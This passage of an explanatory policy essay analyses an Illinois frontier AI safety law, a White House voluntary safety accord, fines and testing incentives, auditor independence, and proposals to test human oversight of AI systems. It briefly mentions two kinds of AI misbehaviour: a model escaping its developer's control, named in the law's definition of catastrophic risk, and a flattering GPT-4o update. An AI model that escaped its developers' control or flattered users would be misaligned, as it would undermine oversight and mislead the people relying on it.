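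The auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised, which is different from testing the model. If the developer's published framework promised ten weeks of tests and the developer ran only two, the auditor should report this, but if the framework promised only two, the auditor would have nothing to report. The developer can also legally change its framework to promise less testing, as long as it publishes the change and the reason within 30 days.

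The law also covers only extreme harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that gave thousands of patients slightly wrong advice would fall outside this definition, as would the flattering GPT-4o update and most of the over-reliance in the experiments.

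#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

A voluntary promise can help if it makes companies trust one another enough to test properly. An outside auditor can help build that trust if rivals learn the audit results. Otherwise, each company knows only what the others have promised, most of which it knew before the accord.

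### Do the rules make early release less attractive?

In the release model, the firm that stopped testing after 2 weeks bore only 30% of the harm from a defect. If a harmful release also led to a certain fine, the firm's best testing time would change as follows.

| Fine | Weeks of testing | Chance the defect remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 33% |
| $1 million | 2.2 | 32% |
| $3 million | 2.5 | 30% |
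| $15 million | 4.1 | 22% |

The largest fine for a first violation in Illinois would therefore justify about one more day of testing to a company, while a fine close to the EU's €15 million would justify two weeks. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than one day's sales. The real effect would be weaker, because the state first has to discover the violation and win its case. Only the Illinois attorney general, not the people harmed, can sue under this law.

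Publicity could matter more than the fine. If a critical audit report made customers leave and helped injured people sue under other laws, the firm might bear 60% of the harm instead of 30%. It would then test for about 5.5 weeks and leave a 17% chance of a defect. But the auditor reports only once a year, so a company that releases a new model every three months may have put four on sale before the auditor reports on any.

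Under required clearance, by contrast, a company that skips the tests cannot legally start selling. This also reduces the pressure from rivals, since they have to wait too. In the release model, requiring every firm to test for 8 weeks instead of 2 would prevent much more harm than the delay costs if half of the systems start with a defect. If only 5% do, the rule would prevent about $2.3 million of expected harm per system but cost $6 million in delay.

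A fixed testing period suits risky systems but delays safe ones unnecessarily. A regulator can reduce the delay by asking for evidence instead of a set number of weeks of testing, or by allowing a limited release while tests continue. Even then, patients miss the benefits of a working device while they wait for it.

### Advantages for large companies

Tests and audits usually cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a small one. If an audit costs $3 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue pays 0.6% of it, and one with $20 billion pays 0.015%. The Illinois law reduces this disadvantage by exempting companies below its revenue threshold from audits. But because the exemption depends on revenue rather than danger, a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a model as powerful as a large company's without an audit. It would still have to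 publish basic information before each release and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Large companies may also find it easier to hire an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The developer chooses its own auditor. It cannot make the fee depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. A state agency could remove that reason by assigning the auditors itself.

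Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the separate state laws cause. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe an emerging patchwork. The deadlines for reporting incidents give some support to both views. California allows 15 days and the other two states allow 72 hours, but a developer that always reports within 72 hours satisfies all three. The Illinois law would also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, if the state accepted one.

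### Testing the reviewer and the system together

None of the four American rules requires an adopter to show that its own staff make better decisions with the system than without it. Green's alternative comes closest. It would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

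Green's proposal would change the incentive for the adopter. Under a simple oversight rule, a council can buy a weak system and appoint a reviewer. The proposal would require the council to find out whether its reviewers and the system together make more errors than its officials alone, and to publish the result before asking for approval. Vendors would then have a reason to sell systems that people can check, because councils could not adopt the others.

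The proposal would be slow, and a small council could not afford a large trial. Several councils could share one if they used the same system for the same task, though each would still have to confirm that its staff had as much time for each case as the staff in the trial. The proposal also would not apply to private adopters, so a law firm or software company could keep using AI without such evidence unless its clients, insurers or professional regulators asked for it.
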